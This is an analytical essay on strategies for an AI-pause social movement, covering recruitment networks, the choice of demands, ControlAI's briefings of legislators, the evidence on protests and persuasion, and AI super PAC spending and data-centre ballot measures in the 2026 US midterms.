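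Let N(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or less. If x people are protesting now, N(x) people will be protesting at the next count, and the crowd stops growing when N(x) = x. With all 100 people available, N(x) = x + 1 until everyone has joined, so the crowd grows by one person at each count.

Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has flu. The first protester still turns up, because N(0) is still 1, but N(1) is also 1, so nobody follows. The other 98 people stay at home, although each is as willing as before. If the person with a threshold of 40 were ill instead, the crowd would stop at 40.

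A poll would barely detect the difference, since losing the person with a threshold of 1 moves the average threshold only from 49.5 to 50. Adding just one person who will come whatever happens restores the crowd to its full size, because N(0) becomes 2 and the person with a threshold of 2 joins, followed by the rest.

A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will. In a large country many people are near every threshold, so one person's absence rarely matters, but the spread of thresholds can. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25. As he widened the curve, final turnout jumped from about 6 people to nearly all 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12. The average person was no more willing to join, but there were now enough unusually willing people to get the others started.

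PauseAI's early groups were small. Da Rui and Fournes say that a group could end, and sometimes did, when one or two of its main volunteers got busy or moved away.

### How movements recruit

People mostly look at what their friends are doing, not at the whole crowd. The best-known evidence for this is Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer. In 1964 civil rights groups recruited students, most of them white and from the North, to spend the summer registering black voters in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and in the project's first days members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers, one of them a newly arrived volunteer.

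The sociologist McAdam found the application forms and in 1986 published a comparison of about 720 students who went with about 240 who withdrew after being accepted. Both groups had given equally committed reasons for wanting to go. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had closer ties to other volunteers.

This is a good comparison because everyone in it had already applied. But it can't show that conviction is unimportant, since conviction may be what made them apply. Students with activist friends may also have been more determined in ways their application forms didn't record. And friends probably matter less to someone deciding whether to spend an afternoon marching through London.

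Damon Centola, also a sociologist, tested a related idea, which he calls complex contagion. News can spread through a single contact, but he thought people need encouragement from several contacts before they do something costly or unfamiliar. In a study published in 2010, he randomly assigned 1,528 members of an online health community to clustered or random networks. In the clustered networks, a person's contacts mostly knew each other. In the random ones, links ran across the whole network, so a message could reach everyone in fewer steps. People heard when one of their contacts joined a health forum. About 54% joined in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones.

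Joining a free forum is much easier than telling colleagues that AI might kill them, so the experiment only modestly supports what PauseAI wants to do. But it suggests why September's tens of thousands of sign-ups produced so few marchers. A frightening headline is enough to make someone fill in a form alone, but people are much more likely to march if they also have three friends going.

Hahrie Han, a political scientist, distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising gets as many people as possible to do something now, such as signing a petition. Organising teaches people to lead and ties them to one another, so that they can later recruit others. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations and found that the most active ones both mobilised and organised. Organising may be easier in chapters whose members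 are already keen, so it could be partly a result of high activity as well as a cause.

By this distinction, PauseAI's one-minute email tool is for mobilising. PauseAI's main method, however, is organising, in which organisers train the next organisers, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a new local leader plan a first event, travels to the city and helps hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter makes sure the group can survive if its leader leaves.

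This method produces growth only if organisers train new ones faster than existing ones quit. If each organiser trains r new ones a year and a fraction d quit, the number grows by a factor of 1 + r − d. To use invented rates, 50 organisers would become about 290 after three years if each trained one more a year and a fifth quit annually, but would fall to 36 if each trained one every two years on average and 60% quit annually. Da Rui and Fournes report three generations of volunteers and new national chapters, which suggests growth so far, but they don't give the rates that would show whether it can last. They say growth is limited by their capacity to train people, not by a shortage of willing ones, and September's sign-ups make that more plausible.

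### Choosing a demand

Da Rui and Fournes think a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. The groups have chosen different demands.

| | Treaty-based pause | Permanent ban | Freeze until there are public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants it | PauseAI | Stop AI; Sanders and Casar, for superintelligence | Irreplaceable, roughly; Sanders and Casar, for other advanced AI |
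| What would end it | Knowing how to build AI safely and under democratic control | Nothing | New rules |
| Who could grant it | Several major powers together | One country, within its borders | One country, within its borders |
| Main weakness | No single politician can deliver it | It gives up benefits many people want | Weak rules would end it |

PauseAI's version is the best answer to the objection that China will win if the West stops, because it asks every major power to stop at once. It is also the hardest to organise around. A voter in Hamburg can ask her representative to support a treaty, but the representative can't produce one, and the voter will have few victories to keep her going. Da Rui and Fournes reply that the same constituency would help any serious safety policy, and that they would back a better approach if one appeared.

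A permanent ban is simple, and nobody has to judge when AI has become safe enough to resume development. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. But a company may learn what a system can do only after training it, so regulators would need a limit they could check beforehand, such as the amount of computing power. Making the ban permanent also goes against CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it.

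The bill would also freeze other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", is closest to this part, since the group wants the public rather than company heads to decide AI's future. A national legislature could pass such a freeze by itself, which makes it the easiest of these demands for voters to enforce. But the industry would then have every reason to lobby for quick and feeble rules, and a movement that had asked only for rules would find it hard to object. (Stop the AI Race puts its demand for a conditional pause to company heads, so it doesn't need a legislature at all.)

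### Extinction alone, or jobs and data centres too

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk only about extinction. *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for keeping other issues out. People who disagree about AI art, drone warfare or self-driving cars can all oppose superintelligence, but every extra position the movement adopts will drive some of them away. The essay cites the Cold War, when East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat but kept that dispute separate from the danger of nuclear war, and cooperated on a hotline and non-proliferation treaties.

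PauseAI mostly agrees. It does not want to be associated with general anti-AI sentiment, and it treats supporters describing themselves in anti-technology terms as a warning sign. It has also tried appealing to people with other objections to AI, but its copyright campaigns attracted little attention. The organisers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI once shared PauseAI's material, with no visible uptake.

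Irreplaceable says its supporters will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". Transformer's essay on "normies", published in spring 2026, defends campaigning on such a wide range of concerns. It cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which extinction came last among AI concerns in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the people AI already harms will fight hardest. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, wants to reach people by "side roads", through their worries about their children and local data centres. Both expect these people to become worried about extinction too.

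The evidence is mixed. McCoy said that extinction talk among rich tech workers would never get hundreds of people to a protest, but PauseAI UK's November march drew hundreds, and its only demand was a pause. Annenberg found that opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while people's broader views of AI stayed the same, which counts against Sherman's indirect approach. PauseAI's failure with the artists is weak evidence, because it relied on a post in a Facebook group, and research on recruitment suggests that approaching strangers is a poor way to win committed members for any cause. Irreplaceable works through organisations whose members already know each other, which should go better.

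The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a movement's members can have different motives and still share one demand. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says anyone may join his group for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions. In the same article, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement held together because its many factions agreed on the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. Irreplaceable also has a single headline demand.

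A broad coalition is hardest to hold together when a government offers part of what it wants. Suppose Congress proposes retraining for displaced workers, limits on surveillance and stricter rules for data centres, but no pause. People who joined to protect their jobs or neighbourhoods could reasonably accept and leave the movement. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many would. Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems came with safety rules and job protections. Members who joined because they fear extinction couldn't accept such an offer, so a movement made up of them would be smaller but much harder to satisfy with partial concessions.

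### Drift and capture by one party

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who opposes building a popular movement at all, told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would drop extinction, the one that ought to be central. He also thinks it could damage the field's best assets, its expert credibility and the vague public support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. McCoy seems right that staying out won't keep AI out of politics, but this is a reason to organise and doesn't settle how many causes to include.

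PauseAI relies on its structure to prevent drift. Its national groups have a lot of freedom but must follow a charter and a code of conduct, and the central team can withdraw a group's right to use the name. This protects the name more than the movement, because members of an expelled group could carry on under another name, and the charter doesn't bind Irreplaceable or Pull the Plug, whose marches most onlookers won't distinguish from PauseAI's.

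Capture by one party may be the more serious danger. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. But voters haven't yet assigned the issue to either party: 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Democrats and Republicans also differ much less on specific safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it.

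The campaign for a freeze looks much more partisan than that. Both of the bill's sponsors are leading progressives, and Irreplaceable's list of partners includes the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement but few groups a Republican would be likely to trust. De Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, says climate change became polarised in the United States and that AI must avoid this "at all costs".

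Polarisation would hurt some demands more than others. A party with a large enough majority and a willing president could pass a domestic freeze by itself, and the movement's close ties to that party might even help. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties. A president can sometimes make an international agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it more easily than a treaty. PauseAI therefore has more to lose than Irreplaceable if a pause comes to look like a left-wing cause, and it can't prevent that just by staying neutral. Somebody would have to organise conservatives, probably through churches and other groups they already belong to.

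## What persuasion alone can achieve

Organising voters takes years, and ControlAI mostly skips it. Its staff warn legislators directly that superintelligence could kill everyone, and ask for their support. Because they have no large bloc of votes to offer or withhold, their record is a good test of what persuasion alone can achieve.

### Briefing legislators one by one

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies that would prevent superintelligence, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most politicians have never heard of extinction risk, and that other groups wrongly treat "persuasion" as the bottleneck. But if a politician acts on what ControlAI tells her, ControlAI has persuaded her, even if it took little argument.

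The group began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. When one agrees to meet, one or, more often, two advisers explain the danger bluntly and ask the parliamentarian to sign a public statement. The advisers later ask signatories to speak out, and then to act in parliament.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that about three full-time ControlAI staff had held more than 160 meetings and collected signatures from 125 parliamentarians by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Among parliamentarians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives newer totals of more than 400 lawmakers briefed in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, with over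 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters.

Policy experts had warned Alfour that politicians could not be talked to about extinction, and these figures show that they were wrong. The 48.5% may not apply to parliamentarians in general, because those who accept a meeting about AI with strangers are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and 160 meetings would cover only about one in nine of Britain's parliamentarians. New signatures also came more slowly in 2026. The group had just over 110 British supporters after its first year or so and 125 by May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July. The group may have run out of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade, or it may have moved its effort to the next step.

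Politicians who sign the statement acknowledge that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. They can sign without believing that extinction is likely or wanting a ban.

Some lawmakers went further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and seek an international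 agreement, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. If nearly all of them were already on ControlAI's list, about three-quarters of its Westminster supporters had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban.

The government refused and was willing only to explore narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law without government support. Parliament did schedule a debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

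lgonza's post ranks ControlAI's campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics. Its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they chose the eight campaigns they compared it with. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", launched in 2005 and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. A motion in support was signed by 412 MPs, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. Friends of the Earth had far more staff than ControlAI, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. But it also had a large constituency behind it, whereas ControlAI has persuaded around 47 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, and has no law yet.

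### A prime minister changes his tone

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to agree on when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). The guardrails cover human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse.

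This looks like persuasion at the highest level, but ControlAI may have had little to do with it. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister credits conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute had just written to warn him that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them. He also had new evidence of harm, since more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. The September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency, and that month he promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, but insiders' warnings were also being widely reported at the time.

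Whoever persuaded him, Burnham has so far taken steps that required little sacrifice from him. None of his four guardrails would stop a company from training a more capable system.

### Statements, a book and expert witnesses

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the best-known statement on extinction risk in May 2023. In one sentence, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted people to know how many experts took the danger seriously, so that others could voice concern without sounding eccentric. About a week later Rishi Sunak's government announced an international summit on AI safety, and that November it founded what became the AI Security Institute. Sunak had met the same three company heads days before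 the statement came out, so the statement may have added little. But ControlAI's statement opens with it, and advisers can cite it to anyone who suspects that only cranks worry about extinction.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, which helped show that the worry isn't confined to one political camp. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 didn't sign this time. Eleven months later Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but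 much else had happened in between, so the statement may not have been what led him to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to convince general readers and officials that only a worldwide ban would be enough. It became a bestseller, but its effect on policy is hard to trace. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about extinction more. Changes in the questions or the sample may explain part of such a steep fall. Few respondents can have read the book, so the survey is also weak evidence about the book's effect.

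Expert testimony reaches far fewer people, but those people can vote on laws. At a US House committee hearing in June 2025, Congressman Dusty Johnson said the evidence had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" (Transformer, *Washington is waking up to AGI*). In September 2026, senators were still drafting the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Parliamentary hearings followed, with witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Those hearings are probably the most that anyone in the movement has achieved with one salary.

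### How far argument moves voters

A mass movement also has to win over voters, which political campaigns have found hard. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before election day.

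Persuasion may work better on AI policy than in general elections, where most people already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact swayed voters in primaries and ballot measures, where they can't rely on party labels. Voters don't yet associate AI with a party, so argument may still sway them, though it would probably work less well if the issue became partisan.

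Kalla and Broockman have had better results with deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a voter's own experiences, listens without judging and shares stories in return. In 2016 they reported that conversations of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020 they published three more experiments, covering 6,869 voters. In the first, conversations that included an exchange of stories reduced hostility towards unauthorised immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations that relied on argument alone had no detectable effect.

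A shift of 0.08 standard deviations would raise support for a policy from 50% to about 53%. If a thousand volunteers each held 50 such conversations, they would win over roughly 1,600 people. That could matter in one close district but would be negligible across the United States. The estimate may be too high for AI, since few voters have a story of their own to tell about superintelligence.

There are fewer experiments on AI itself. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is some evidence against the accusation that campaigners distract the public from present problems. But people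 remained much more worried about the immediate harms, and a reaction measured just after reading a headline may not last more than a few days.

Social Change Lab's proposed experiment, described on Manifund, would test whether such messages also make people act. It would divide 1,600 participants among eight messages, or about 200 people for each. If half of them would sign a petition anyway, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, far larger than the effect of most political messages.

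Persuading more voters may not be the most urgent job. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and none of these experiments shows that an argument can make AI matter more to them than the cost of living.

### Where persuasion stops working

Britain's government had accepted much of the case before ControlAI sent its first email. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, and the House of Lords Library notes that both the current and previous governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. Britain still has no such law. A whole government can therefore agree without acting, like the nervous legislator da Rui and Fournes describe.

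The politicians who have signed up tend to have less to lose. About half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are peers, who never face an election, and the September letter's signatories included 15 former ministers. A backbencher who signs risks some ridicule, while a minister who brings in a ban has to fight the industry and answer for lost investment. Persuasion may therefore work best on the people with the least power to act, though they can pass the argument on. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who endorses the campaign, made the case for a ban to security specialists in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI (Browne, 2026).

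Convincing people of the danger also doesn't determine what they will want done about it. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat and putting guardrails in place. She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. The two aims are compatible if the investment goes into specialised systems, but a government could easily invest and postpone the guardrails.

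The three company heads who signed the 2023 statement are the clearest example of people who believe the warning but keep developing AI. OpenAI released a new model the same day Sanders announced his ban.

Industry also argues back, and it has much better access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. Many of the industry meetings may have been about data centres or skills, and ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers. Even so, ministers hear the case for growth far more often than the case for caution. Experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman suggest that this matters. When people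 received opposing messages weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one.

In the United States, the AI industry is spending money on elections rather than relying on argument. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, helps elect sympathetic candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). A briefing can't match that, because a member of Congress may believe all of it and still fear the group's adverts.

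### The persuaders' reply

ControlAI's first answer is that hardly anyone has tried to persuade lawmakers. It says most of them have never heard about superintelligence or its risks, and it often meets people who first hear of them in the meeting and leave as supporters. If so, it is too early to conclude that informed politicians won't act. This argument was strong in 2024, but it is weaker now that a prime minister talks publicly about AI improving itself without human direction, and it will keep weakening as more politicians hear the case and the law stays the same.

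A second answer is that beliefs outlast pressure, since a convinced politician may work on the issue for decades after a crowd goes home. A peer who called for a ban and an international agreement in a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 had first spoken on the subject in the chamber in their twenties (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Institutions can last longer than careers. The institute Sunak founded was still there to warn Burnham after Sunak left office in 2024.

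Support from elected politicians is less durable because voters can replace them. The Conservative Environment Network spent years building a caucus of more than 130 MPs, but had 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's practice of recruiting across parties and in the House of Lords therefore makes sense.

The best argument for persuasion is that a law still needs committed support after it passes. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's head, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that without genuine conviction, people and countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence or stay vigilant as circumstances change. Prohibition in the United States supports that view. The Anti-Saloon League organised voters against politicians who wouldn't support a ban on alcohol, and some politicians gave in and voted for the ban but kept drinking. Congress then never paid for enough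 agents to enforce it. A halt to frontier AI would require years of inspections, and governments would have to refuse many requests from companies for exemptions. A minister who had agreed to the halt only to keep her seat could let it fail by underfunding the inspectors, and few voters would notice.

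## How protests and elections move politicians

A politician can learn from a protest what some people think and how much they will give up to act on it. A poll would measure public opinion better, but people's willingness to make sacrifices is hard to learn any other way. That willingness also matters more to her career, because people who give up a Saturday to march are more likely than most to remember how she voted. The marchers persuade her if she takes their alarm as evidence that AI is dangerous, and force her if she worries about losing their votes.

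### What a crowd reveals

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann worked out what a politician can infer from turnout in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). In simplified form, the model has four steps:

1. Each citizen has some first-hand evidence about whether a policy is failing. The politician can't see that evidence directly.
2. Protesting costs time or money. Committed activists come whatever they have seen, while moderates come only if their own experience was bad enough to justify the cost.
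3. The politician counts the crowd and subtracts the activists she expected anyway.
4. If enough people are left over, she concludes that the policy really is failing and changes it.

Suppose a town has 200 activists and 1,000 moderates. If a policy is doing slight harm, 10% of the moderates have had a bad experience with it, and they and the activists make a crowd of 300. If it is doing serious harm, half of the moderates have, and the crowd is 700. A politician who knows these figures can tell the two situations apart by counting the protesters, and she can ignore a crowd of 200, however loud. The count is useful because protesting takes effort, which keeps moderates with only a faint grievance at home. If it took one click, they would join in, and she would learn much less from the total.

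Lohmann later applied the model to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which grew from a few thousand people in September 1989 to hundreds of thousands by the end of October. East Germany's rulers could dismiss the first marchers as troublemakers, but not the ordinary citizens who joined later.

By the same reasoning, a British minister could have dismissed PauseAI's 300 marchers in February 2026 as the usual activists. November's crowd of up to a thousand is harder to dismiss, unless she thinks it grew only because PauseAI got better at organising.

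But the people of Leipzig knew from experience what their government was like, while most marchers in London have no private evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. A minister can learn a lot about voters from their turnout but very little about the danger, so the marchers can force her to act much more easily than they can persuade her. AI company employees are an exception, since they have seen things she hasn't. She might learn more about the risk from a few dozen of them protesting outside their own office than from a thousand members of the public.

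The sociologist Charles Tilly listed four things that protesters display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Marchers show worthiness by behaving soberly and bringing clergy or parents with children. They show unity by carrying the same banners and chanting the same slogans, and commitment by turning out in bad weather or accepting some sacrifice. Tilly thought that strength in one could make up for weakness in another, but that a complete lack of any one would ruin the display.

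In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), the political scientist LaGina Gause compared protests in the early 1990s with later votes in the US House. She found that legislators were more likely to support protesters from low-resource groups, such as poor or black constituents, than better-off protesters. She argues that protesting is a stronger sign of commitment when people have few resources, for example when they can barely afford to miss work. This evidence is observational, and disadvantaged groups may protest mainly about their most urgent grievances, which could also explain the pattern.

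If Gause is right, a legislator should give more weight to a nurse who loses a day's wages to protest than to a software engineer who protests on a free weekend. Irreplaceable held its October walkout on a Tuesday and had a nurses' union among its partners, so the walkout was better able to show this kind of commitment than a Saturday march would have been. The legislator would still need to know who had walked out and whether they lived in her district.

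### Do politicians respond?

It is hard to tell whether protests change anything, because big protests tend to happen where opinion is already moving. Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rain to get round this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. The researchers compared counties where it rained that day with counties where rain had been equally likely but didn't fall. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so later differences between the two groups probably came from differences in rally size.

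Dry weather led to bigger rallies, stronger local movements and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards. The researchers estimated that each extra protester produced 7 to 14 extra Republican votes, and concluded that the rallies changed people's views as well as revealing them.

Because one storm soaks many neighbouring counties, the study contains fewer independent comparisons than counties. A bigger problem for AI campaigners is that Tea Party supporters had a party to vote for and a recession that had already made the economy the main issue, while voters who want an AI pause have neither. Even if the estimate carried over, it would not help them much yet. If 1,200 people joined October's walkout across 50 cities, they would have produced about 170 to 340 votes per city.

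Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's four qualities in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed about 270 Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited to vary qualities such as the crowd's size and unity. Numbers and unity had the strongest effects. Politicians who saw a large or united crowd thought the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to say they would act.

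The result on unity suggests that if the AI movement's marches combine calls for a pause with concerns about copyright and data centres, they may gain numbers but lose unity. But the experiment measured what politicians said just after watching a short clip, before any lobbyist could reply, and Da Rui and Fournes complain that politicians express concern about AI and then do nothing.

Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015) describes a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan, in which they randomly chose which state legislators would get phone calls from constituents. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. That is a large effect for a cheap tactic, and good news for PauseAI, whose email tool works on a similar principle. But no industry stood to lose money from the bill, and a state legislator hears from far fewer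 people than a member of Congress does. Calls may be enough to win the vote of a legislator who is already leaning towards yes, but may not outweigh pressure from an industry that can pay for adverts against her.

If a legislator doesn't know what her voters want, telling her may be enough to change her vote, without a campaign. Before a special session in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

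This result may not hold elsewhere. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators similar information on several issues and reported in 2021 that only 11% looked at it. Those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards. On AI, any legislator who reads the news already knows that most people want development to slow down, so another survey would add little.

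Most of these studies give the movement some reason for hope, but none tested what happens when a legislator expects a rich opponent to punish her for agreeing. The November 2026 midterms came much closer to testing that.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

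These are some of the contested races in which they spent money:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, with an allied group | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint conceded |
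| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The table shows that Leading the Future got the result it wanted in two of its four races, and Public First, on the safety side, in one of its three. Public First spent by far the most on Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost even though the group outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, gave a more favorable account of the safety side the morning after the election, writing that safety groups had "won big" and that Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered.

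But it isn't clear what the industry gained by beating him, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the industry's money against the candidate it backed, calling her opponent "Data Center Darline", and won by 4.4 percentage points.

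A group's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group can raise it by giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election money into safe seats, according to Stan.

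*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million behind the losers. But the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so that total is weak evidence about AI money.

These results may matter most for what legislators fear. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers believing the groups can't be beaten, and the same was probably true of Leading the Future. It launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. It also reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.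 Legislators who kept quiet about AI to avoid Leading the Future's adverts now have less reason to do so.

That lowers the political risk of supporting a safety law without adding any reward for supporting a pause. The effect may not last, since three sources (Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman with his wife) each gave Leading the Future $25 million and could do so again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites reporting that AI spending in the 2028 election will far exceed spending in the midterms.

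Pause campaigners also can't assume that Public First's money will support their cause. Its best-known backer, Anthropic, is building frontier AI, and the company's chief executive calls a pause undesirable.

Spending on both sides had a partisan slant, which matters to anyone who wants to keep AI from becoming a party issue. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that AI-sceptic groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

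### Data centres on the ballot

The industry did far worse where voters could decide directly. On 3 November, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Most of the other results were presumably defeats for proposals that favoured data centres. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

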